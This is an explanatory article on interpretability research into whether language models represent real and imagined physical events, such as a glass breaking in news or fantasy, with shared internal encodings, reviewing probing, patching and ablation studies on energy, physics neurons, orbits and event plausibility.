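# Whether AI Models Represent Imagined Scenarios and Real-World Physics in the Same Way

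## What it would mean for a model to share one representation of real and imagined events

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The text includes news reports, physics textbooks, novels, fairy tales and thought experiments, and it is full of physical events, such as things falling, spilling and breaking. Some of these events happened, while others belong to an *imagined scenario*, a situation that the text does not present as fact, such as a story, a hypothetical or a world with different physical laws. Whether a model encodes physical events in the same way in both cases is a question for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

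A text's *frame* is the way it presents an event. The same event, a dropped glass breaking, can appear in at least four frames. In a factual report, a newspaper says that a waiter at a state dinner dropped a glass, which shattered on the marble. In realistic fiction, a woman drops a glass in her kitchen. In fantasy, a wizard drops one in his tower. In a text with altered laws, objects fall upwards, and a glass slips out of someone's hand and breaks against the ceiling. The first three texts rely on the same physics: glass is brittle, dropped objects fall down, and hitting a hard surface breaks the glass. The fourth changes only the direction in which objects fall.

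A good model can continue all four texts sensibly, but the continuations alone don't show how it produces them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses perfectly by looking up prepared answers. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads. But a big enough lookup table would pass any test that checks only outputs, so evidence of how a model produces its answers has to come from inside the model.

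### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. At this point "glass" has the same list in all four texts. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms what has gathered there and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step for layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

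$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has made its contribution. Each layer adds to the list and leaves the earlier contributions in the sum. The list that a token has after a given layer is its *hidden state*, or activation. From the last token's final hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

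By the middle layers, the hidden state at "glass" in the fantasy novel can contain information from "wizard" and "dropped". In a typical language model, each word's hidden state can draw only on that word and the words before it. If a story ends with "and then she woke up", the ending reveals that the events were a dream, but it can't affect the hidden states at the earlier words where the glass broke.

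Many properties seem to vary along a *direction*, a line in the space of hidden states. If $\phi$ is the direction for "broken", the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly a hidden state $h$ represents the glass as broken, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should make the model treat the glass as more broken. The strongest version of this idea is that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found curved and other nonlinear encodings. They add that a direction that works for a concept may not be its only encoding. Someone who finds the direction for "broken" in news reports could therefore easily miss a second one that operates in fairy tales.

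### Reading hidden states and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. For "broken", they would collect hidden states from many texts about dropped objects, label each text by whether the object broke, and fit $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the hidden states contain information about breakage. The probe has to be simple because a complex one may compute the answer itself from partial information, or even fit noise. A standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

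The other methods change something and observe the output. *Steering* adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ is often the average hidden state over texts that have a property minus the average over texts that lack it. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) describes how his group edited the hidden state for Sundar Pichai, subtracting the encoding of "CEO of Google" and adding one for Apple. The model then wrote about Pichai as an Apple executive, though it had ignored the same claim in the prompt. Steering can be brittle, and it can work through pathways the experimenter did not intend.

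*Patching* replaces hidden states from one input with those from another. In another experiment that Andreas describes, one text leaves a first beaker empty and another leaves a second beaker empty. The experimenters combined the hidden states for the two empty beakers, a combination that no actual text had produced. The model's continuations fitted a world with both beakers empty much more often than they fitted the situation in either original text.

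*Ablation* disables chosen neurons or directions to see what stops working. To ablate a direction $w$, one subtracts from the hidden state whatever part of it lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If ablating a piece of information makes a model's behaviour worse, the model was probably relying on it, provided the ablation did not damage something else. If behaviour does not change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

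### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe can show that a hidden state contains some information without showing that later layers use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the simplest way this could happen. A hidden state has two parts, and the probe finds the information in one while the rest of the network reads only the other. In the case of the glass, a model might encode that the wizard's glass has shattered and still write that he drank from it.

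Studies of real networks have found this gap between what probes can read and what the network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Probes could read many task variables from the networks' hidden states, but ablating the directions the probes found did about as much damage as ablating random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch both ways in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that contain objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the activations for those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

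A model can also use the information that researchers can read from its hidden states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into many separate features and ranked them by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the output. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Li and colleagues discuss an older example, a network that predicted the text of Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. When its developers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive reviews.

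### Three conditions for a shared representation

A model has a *shared representation* of a physical property if it encodes that property the same way for real and imagined events and uses the encoding in both cases. Evidence for a shared representation has three levels of strength.

1. Readout: probes can read the same property in both frames, with a separate probe for each if need be.
2. Transfer: a probe that has seen only one frame, say news reports, also works on the other.
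3. Swapping: researchers can exchange hidden states between the frames, and the model's behaviour changes in the right way.

Readout is weak evidence of a shared representation because it can succeed even when the model encodes real and imagined events in unrelated ways. Suppose a breaking glass pushes hidden states along a direction $u$ in news reports and along a perpendicular direction $v$ in fantasy. A separate probe for each frame would score perfectly. But because $u^\top v = 0$, the news probe would do no better than chance on fantasy. Successful transfer rules this case out, but it doesn't show that the model uses the encoding in either frame, so swapping is also needed.

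A researcher could test for a shared encoding with a story in which a wizard's glass lands on a cushion and survives, by patching in the hidden state from a report on a state dinner where a waiter's glass shatters. If the encoding is shared, the story should continue with shards on the floor and still be about a wizard. If the glass stays whole, the patch carried nothing that the model uses in fantasy. If the text turns into a report on a state dinner, the patch carried the factual setting as well as the physical outcome.

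Work on translation has already met a similar condition, with languages in place of frames. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, adapted a method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They recorded a small multilingual model's hidden states while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and averaged those states. Then they patched the average into a prompt that asked for the Estonian word for "skirt" in French. The model answered "moulin", French for "mill". An encoding tied to Spanish or Polish could not have changed the concept and left the output in French. Across 256 pairs of concepts and for most pairs of languages, the patched model produced the new word about as accurately as when it translated that word normally, or more so. When the researchers read the outputs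 by hand, they found that some of the apparent gains came from patching that stopped the model from copying a word that looks the same in both languages, rather than from better translation.

Frames are a harder case than languages because a frame can change what is physically possible, while "mill" and "moulin" name the same thing. If the encoding is shared, patching "broken" from the newspaper into the upward-falling world should work. But patching in "about to hit the floor" should conflict with the rest of the text, and it isn't obvious what the right effect would be.

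### Four possible answers

There are four main possibilities. A model might have one encoding of physical events, with nothing to mark whether they are real. It might have one encoding plus a separate signal of *reality status*, meaning whether the model treats an event as factual, fictional, unlikely, impossible or nonsensical. It might have a separate encoding for events of each status. Or it might have no encoding of physical events at all, and have learned only which words tend to go together.

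| Answer | Readout | Transfer | Swapping | Reality status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoding, unmarked | Works in both frames | Works | Works | No usable trace; story events leak into factual answers |
| One encoding plus a reality signal | Works in both frames | Works | Works, and the frame stays put | Readable, and open to steering without changing the physics |
| Separate encodings | Works in both frames | Near chance | Fails, or brings the frame along | Built into each encoding |
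| Text regularities only | Works as far as word associations go | Works where vocabulary overlaps | May change the wording, not the physical consequences | Follows genre vocabulary |

A model that continues a fantasy novel as a fantasy novel must carry the genre somewhere in its hidden states, so the unmarked answer, on which nothing distinguishes real events from imagined ones, can't be literally true of it. That answer is a serious option only in a weaker form, in which the model tracks style but not whether an event happened. To test whether a supposed signal of reality status tracks more than style, one could steer along it and ask the model whether the event happened and whether the glass is broken. If the signal represents reality status, only the first answer should change. If the model instead encodes real and imagined events separately, disabling the neurons behind factual physics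 should not stop it from predicting that the wizard's glass breaks.

The text-regularities answer is the easiest to underrate. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran several well-known probing studies on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near and involve no processing of the passage. Vectors for place names alone accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, against 88 to 91 per cent for probes on the language model Llama-2. In stories written under instructions never to name the character's emotion, the vectors were still enough to identify the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing. Barenholtz concludes that successful probing cannot by itself establish that a language model has a world model,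 but does not claim that language models lack them. The same caution applies to frames, because a probe for "fantasy" may be responding to words such as "tower" and "spell" even after the word "wizard" has been deleted.

Reordering the words in a sentence can test whether a probe relies on more than the individual words. "The wizard caught the glass before it hit the floor" and "The glass hit the floor before the wizard caught it" contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical. A probe that can tell which glass probably broke must be using something the model computed from the sentence.

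The results could well be mixed. A model could use the same encoding of brittleness in all four texts but not the same encoding of which way things fall, or its encodings for the different frames could overlap in some layers but not in others.

### Which kind of world model

People often frame this question as whether a language model has a "world model", but the term has more than one meaning. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which simulate how an environment changes so that a robot or other agent can plan, from implicit ones, which are predictive structure inside a network. Andreas places world models on a scale, which he illustrates with models of the solar system. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be next, but only for the orbits its maker built in. A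 full physical simulation can show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. He puts language models somewhere between the map and the orrery.

The sense of "world model" that matters for the glass is implicit and fairly modest. Li and colleagues define it precisely, saying that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified state of the world from its hidden states. For the newspaper, the world is what happened at the dinner, and the simplified state might be just "broken" or "intact". The world model is *learned* if an equally simple function could not have read that state straight from the input, which is the same worry that static word vectors raise. It is *causal* if it affects the output. In fiction there is no real glass, so the "world" has to be the situation that the text describes. The definition does not require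 any simulation. It is enough for the newspaper, the short story and the novel, but the upward-falling glass requires more, because the model has to change one physical law and follow the effects until the glass reaches the ceiling.

They also allow a world model to be *local*, meaning that it operates only for some inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems can have local world models at best. For example, a model of falling glass would be local if it operated on news reports but not on stories with wizards.

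## How text-trained models represent physical quantities and carry out physical reasoning

A model can use the same encoding of a breaking glass for news reports and fantasies only if it has such an encoding. Early test results gave some reason to doubt that models do. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova et al., 2025) tested 20 open models on 4,374 short items about everyday situations. The models had 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each item has two almost identical contexts and two almost identical sentences, and the model has to match each sentence to the context that makes it plausible. Every model did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations.

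Later models do much better on tests of this kind. In a 2026 study, six larger models answered both versions of a paired physical question correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier models' scores, because the questions differ and most of the newer prompts included two worked examples. Without the examples, accuracy was too low for the study's purposes. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes an 80-question test of spatial knowledge about three-dimensional graphics, on which some current models score above 90 per cent. The remaining errors include mixing up left-handed and right-handed coordinates and placing objects at the wrong depth.

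So current models have a good deal of physical knowledge, but the scores don't show what form it takes.

### Energy in a forecast of masses and springs

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of physical quantities that never appear in the text a model reads. They simulated three masses in a row, with a spring between each neighbouring pair, and wrote out the positions as three-digit numbers. They then prompted Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, to act as a physics simulator. The prompt named the type of system and listed the positions at 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 past time steps. The model had to forecast the third mass's position over the next 32 steps, and the researchers filled in the true positions of the first two masses at each step.

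The total energy of such a system is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \tfrac{1}{2} k_i \left(l_i - |x_i - x_{i+1}|\right)^2$$

where $m$ is a mass, $v$ its velocity, $x$ its position, $k$ the stiffness of a spring and $l$ its natural length. The first sum is the kinetic energy of the moving masses, and the other is the potential energy in the springs. The prompt contains only the positions.

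Forecasts improved as the history got longer. Song and colleagues measured the forecasts' errors in both position and the change in position from step to step, because always predicting the average position can give an acceptable error on position alone.

They then recorded the model's hidden state at the separator just before the third position, in eleven layers. For each of the 5,120 numbers $h_j$ in the hidden state and each physical quantity $Q$, they computed the absolute Pearson correlation across time steps and runs:

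$$\rho(h_j, Q) = \left| \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h_j, Q)}{\sigma_{h_j}\, \sigma_Q} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that plotting one variable against the other gives a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. They reported the thirty highest correlations in each layer.

Kinetic and potential energy correlated only weakly with the numbers in early layers and most strongly with those in the middle layers. The correlations grew as the history got longer. This looks like an *in-context representation*, an encoding that a model forms from the prompt without any change to its weights. Systems of two and four masses showed a similar pattern across layers, though the correlations were much lower for four masses. Among Qwen3 models, the peak correlation rose with model size. The Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families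 showed noticeably different patterns.

As a control, Song and colleagues replaced total energy with random numbers of the same scale, and the correlations largely disappeared. As a second control, they compared successful forecasts with failed ones, in which the model's output had collapsed to a nearly constant value. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy were higher when the forecast succeeded, while correlations with the third mass's position were higher when it failed. All the failures were of this kind, so the comparison may not hold for forecasts that fail in other ways.

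The evidence is weakest for total energy, the quantity in the paper's headline result. The simulated system loses no energy, so total energy is constant within a run, and the analysis covered only 20 successful runs and 20 failed ones. If 5,120 unrelated numbers also stayed steady within each run, the best 30 would typically reach correlations of about 0.6 or more by chance across 20 runs. The random control addresses this problem only if it also used a single value for each run. Chance is a less likely explanation for the correlations with kinetic and potential energy, because these change from step to step.

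Positions alone also can't determine a system's energy. Multiplying every mass and stiffness by ten makes the energy ten times larger without changing the motion. The prompt gives neither masses nor stiffnesses, so a number in the hidden state that correlates with energy must reflect something about the motion, such as how far or how fast the masses swing. That is still a physical property, but "energy" may be too specific a name for it.

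To find out whether the forecast depends on these numbers, Song and colleagues computed an attribution score for each one,

$$a_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the digits that the model wrote for the third position. The score estimates how much $S$ would change if $h_j$ grew or shrank slightly in proportion to its size. They ranked the 5,120 numbers by their correlation with a given quantity, put them into groups, and fitted a line relating each group's attribution to its correlation. For the energy quantities the line sloped upwards in successful forecasts, most steeply in the middle layers. In other words, the numbers that correlated more with energy also mattered more to the forecast. In failed forecasts the slope was generally near zero. For the third mass's position and velocity it was generally near zero in both cases, which Song and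 colleagues take to mean that the model merely carries a reflection of the digits it has read, while it puts energy to use.

This is suggestive, but attribution doesn't isolate the effect of energy. A number that correlates with energy may affect the forecast because it also encodes something else, and the score estimates the effect of changing the whole number, not just the energy information in it. A direct test would be to steer the model towards higher energy and see whether the forecast swings more widely. Song and colleagues did not try this. They note that energy is continuous, unlike the either-or concepts that researchers usually steer, and that it is unclear how to construct a suitable direction. The experiment also presented the system only as a physics simulation, so it doesn't show whether the same numbers would correlate with energy if the masses and springs were parts of a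 machine in a story.

### Neurons for physical reasoning

Brain imaging suggests that people use largely separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models divide the work in a similar way. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks from these four domains, including tasks about everyday physics described in words.

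Each task consists of pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question describes a glass lampshade falling from a counter onto a tile floor, and the right answer is "breaks". The second describes someone hitting a racquetball against the wall of a court, and the right answer is "bounces". Other physical tasks ask whether a thing floats or sinks, dissolves or settles, melts or freezes, or stands steadily. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model answered both questions correctly.

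To find the neurons behind an answer, they used *attribution patching*, a quick approximation to patching one neuron at a time. The neurons in question are the individual units inside the MLPs, between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them per model. For the lampshade and the racquetball, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{lampshade}} - z_i^{\text{racquetball}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

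where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers "breaks" to "bounces". The difference in brackets shows how differently the neuron responds to the two questions, and the gradient shows how much a small change in the neuron would shift the answer. A neuron needs both to score highly. One that reacts to the word "glass" but has no effect on the answer gets a score near zero.

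For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

Han and colleagues then intervened on those neurons. Suppose a set of neurons comes from the floating-and-sinking task. While the model answers the lampshade question, the researchers give those neurons the activations they would have had on the racquetball question. If the neurons also affect the model's judgement of whether things break, its answer should shift towards "bounces". They call this ablation, though it is closer to patching. Across the physical tasks, intervening on one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 16.0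 percentage points on other physical tasks and by 4.1 points on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
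| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The four domains are only partly separate, and the physical tasks are the least separate when measured by neuron overlap. The separation also weakens as more neurons are included. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap is 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them.

The size of the loss depends heavily on what replaces the activations. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, giving the physical-reasoning neurons misleading activations lowered its score on physical tasks by 14.9 points. Setting them to zero lowered it by 3.7 points, and setting them to their average lowered it by only 1.8. Both of these losses were larger than those in other domains. These neurons can evidently push the model towards a wrong answer, but it mostly doesn't need them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

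The researchers also examined longer answers by asking Qwen2.5-32B to compare two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. They silenced the top 5 per cent of neurons for one domain at a time. Silencing the language neurons made the model's grammar worse, but it still correctly predicted that the heated band would pull back more weakly. When they silenced the physical-reasoning neurons instead, the sentences were grammatical but the physics was wrong.

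Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the neurons might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It handled the language tasks well but got both versions of a physical question right only 5 per cent of the time, far below chance, because it tended to give the same answer to both. GPT-2 had separate neurons for language but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning, so the questions and method don't produce the pattern by themselves. The result is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because attribution patching identifies neurons that change the answer, and GPT-2's answer rarely changed between versions.

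Han and colleagues tested more directly whether the wording of the prompts explained the neuron overlap. They grouped the 46 tasks by neuron overlap and by text similarity, then scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of text similarity, a network trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things, scored 0.39, and static word vectors like those Barenholtz used scored 0.36. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their wording predicted. This extra overlap was about a third as large when the sentence network measured similarity as when static word vectors did, so wording probably explains part of the pattern, but not all.

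These experiments don't settle whether a model uses the same neurons for fantasy. The physical questions describe small, realistic invented scenes, such as a person called Ravi dropping a rubber duck into a bath. Han and colleagues mention that predicting the next word in a detective novel may require physical reasoning, such as working out whether a bullet could have come through a window, but they did not test stories. One could easily extend their method to stories by rewriting the lampshade questions so that a wizard drops the lampshade in his tower, finding the top neurons again, and checking whether disabling the original ones still makes the answer worse.

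Two tasks could use exactly the same neurons and still encode information differently. In a network with two neurons, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ each involve both neurons, but they are perpendicular, so a probe trained on one would not transfer to the other. Han and colleagues' interventions can't rule this out, because when they altered the lampshade question, they took the replacement activations from the racquetball question in the same task. The result shows that the two tasks rely on some of the same neurons, but not that those neurons encode physical outcomes in the same way in both.

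### Orbits predicted without Newton's law

A network can predict motion very accurately without having learned the law behind it. Similarly, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be, without knowing the law that explains them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would learn only the shape of the orbits, as Kepler did, or Newton's law.

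Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its training data contained no text, only the coordinates of the sun and planets over time, and it learned to predict the next coordinates almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further on new tasks, reasoning that the way a network generalises from a few examples shows what it has already learned. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should easily learn to predict any quantity that depends simply on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. Instead, it often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

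The model's predictions of force were even worse. Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the strength of gravity, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fit its outputs. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time from the outputs of a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases and had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

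Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually had the same legal moves as the right one. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for telling boards apart only when their differences affect the next move.

The same study also tested three language models that were among the most advanced in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of gravity given for ten of them, and had to predict it for the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data must have included many texts about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces.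 It may therefore have measured whether a model recognises unlabelled numbers as forces more than whether it understands forces. The models are also no longer current.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had trained it. The original set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never learned this properly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud in the trained network's token encodings. A network needs accurate positions to work out the distances it uses to calculate gravity.

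They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to its inputs during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. The transformer then predicted orbits well, but it represented them as Kepler did, by the shape of the ellipse more than by the force. Probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions from the transformer's hidden states with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) When the transformer received only the last two positions instead of the last hundred, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

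Newton's law makes this understandable. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position of a planet is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Two positions are enough for this calculation, but they give a network little to fit an ellipse to. With a hundred positions, fitting the ellipse is possible and also works better, because small errors in any one position matter less. The network with the longer view made the more accurate predictions.

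The reply shows that a transformer can encode the force, but its only evidence is that a probe can read the force from the network. Rearranging the equation gives the gravitational force as a weighted sum of three positions, two that the network receives and one that it has to output. A probe could therefore recover the force from those positions even if the network never calculated it as a step towards its prediction. Liu and colleagues did not alter the encoded force to test whether the predicted path would change.

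If their result carries over to language, a model reading about the falling glass may fit the overall pattern of the text rather than calculate from the glass's latest state. Language models read long passages, and in these experiments longer contexts favoured pattern fitting. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would cope with cases far outside its training data. An invented law of gravity would be one such case, since the orbits might not be ellipses.

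### Encoded quantities that a prediction ignores

Experiments that do alter an encoded quantity have given a surprising result. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum from its current state. A probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's hidden states with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Liao and Cao then overwrote that energy with the energy from a different state of the pendulum. If $\hat{u}$ is the direction that the probe found, scaled to length 1, and $h'$ is the hidden state for the other pendulum state, the altered hidden state is

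$$\tilde{h} = h + \left(\hat{u}^\top h' - \hat{u}^\top h\right)\hat{u}$$

They repeated this for many pairs of states and measured the correlation $\tau$ between the change in energy and the change in the network's output. If the network used the encoded energy, $\tau$ should be close to 1. It was −0.01, so the network made no detectable use of the energy even though it encoded it perfectly.

A simple explanation is that the pendulum's angle and speed already determine what happens next, so a network that has both doesn't need the energy to predict it. Liao and Cao then kept the same hidden states and trained a new output to predict the highest point of the swing, which depends on energy, and $\tau$ rose to 0.97. This is less surprising than their paper's title suggests, because an output trained to predict something that depends on energy has to use information about energy in the hidden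 states. But it does confirm that the probe had found a usable direction, so the first result wasn't due to a faulty probe.

The same result held for an electrical circuit, a planet's orbit and Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to predict the flow of fluids. In Poseidon-B, probes read kinetic energy with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but overwriting it had almost no effect on the predicted flow ($\tau$ = 0.06). Like ablation, overwriting a single direction can miss other copies of the same quantity. Liao and Cao found such copies of the energy, and they acknowledge that changing one direction therefore underestimates how much the networks use it. They report that overwriting up to 16 directions at once still made no difference to next-state predictions.

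Whether a network uses a quantity it encodes can affect its accuracy. Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. Probes read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but only six used it. Those six kept their accuracy when the shortcut stopped working, while the other six, which had relied on the shortcut, failed badly. The overwriting test, unlike the probes, predicted this difference almost exactly.

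Liao and Cao also tested networks, including a transformer, that had to predict motion from a series of past states, much as Qwen3-14B does with the masses and springs. Energy was again easy to read, and overwriting it again did not change the prediction. Qwen3-14B is far larger and has only positions to work from, so it may have more use for a summary of the motion. Song and colleagues' attribution scores suggest that it does. But only an intervention like Liao and Cao's could show that Qwen3-14B uses energy in its forecasts. It would replace the encoded energy in one run with that from another and check whether the predicted swings get wider or narrower.

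## How models separate likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

To distinguish events that could happen from those that couldn't, a model must represent ordinary and impossible events differently. Encoding a quantity such as energy isn't enough. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in the hidden states of 11 language models. They sorted events into four *modal categories* ("modal" means concerning possibility and necessity), which they illustrated with ways of chilling a drink.

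| Category | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Chilling a drink using ice | Possible and commonplace |
| Unlikely | Chilling a drink using snow | Possible but not commonplace |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | Breaks a law of nature, but could happen in a world with other laws |
| Nonsensical | Chilling a drink using yesterday | Makes no sense in any world, because of an error of meaning |

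The impossible category matters most for imagined scenarios. Chilling a drink with fire is impossible in our world, but readers can follow a fantasy novel in which flames are cold. Chilling a drink with yesterday is nonsensical, because no change in the laws of physics would allow it. The glass that falls upwards is impossible in the same way as the cold flame, and a model that treated it as nonsense would have little basis for predicting that the glass hits the ceiling.

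An event's modal category (likely, unlikely, impossible or nonsensical) is separate from its frame (whether it is presented as fiction or fact). A glass shattering on the floor of a wizard's tower is physically likely even though it is fictional, and a newspaper can report an impossible event by mistake. Category and frame are both part of an event's reality status, but a model could easily track one and not the other.

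### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor guide

The simplest approach is to ignore the hidden states and look at how probable the model finds each sentence. For a sentence $s$ made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the score is

$$\log P(s) = \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This measures how likely someone is to write the sentence, not how likely the event is. People rarely write that they breathed this morning, though breathing is constant, and they often write about dragons, which don't exist.

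*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested how well five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, separate possible events from impossible ones and likely events from unlikely ones. The models scored pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. When one version was impossible, as with "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the possible version higher in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs. When both versions were possible, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier one higher in only 74 to 84 per cent of pairs. People rated the likelier version higher in 95 per cent.

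The scores also depended heavily on the words used. Swapping the teacher and the laptop turns a sensible event into an absurd one, so a measure of plausibility should not give both versions similar scores. But the models' scores for the two versions were strongly correlated, between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on the model and the type of sentence. People's ratings had a correlation of −0.29 for sentences of the teacher-and-laptop type. When near-synonyms replaced the original words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", people rated the new sentence much as they rated the original (a correlation of 0.90 across such pairs), but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. Kauf and colleagues concluded that one can't infer an event's plausibility directly from its probability.

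Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the test harder by including impossible endings that fit the topic and possible endings that don't. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with a doctor, a patient, a guest, the medication or a stamp. A guest could discover a cure even though the word has little to do with diseases, while "medication" fits the topic but can't discover anything. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, on 154 sentences of this kind, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

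| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible ending scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 94% |
| Guest | Stamp | 75% |
| Patient | Medication | 73% |
| Guest | Medication | 17% |

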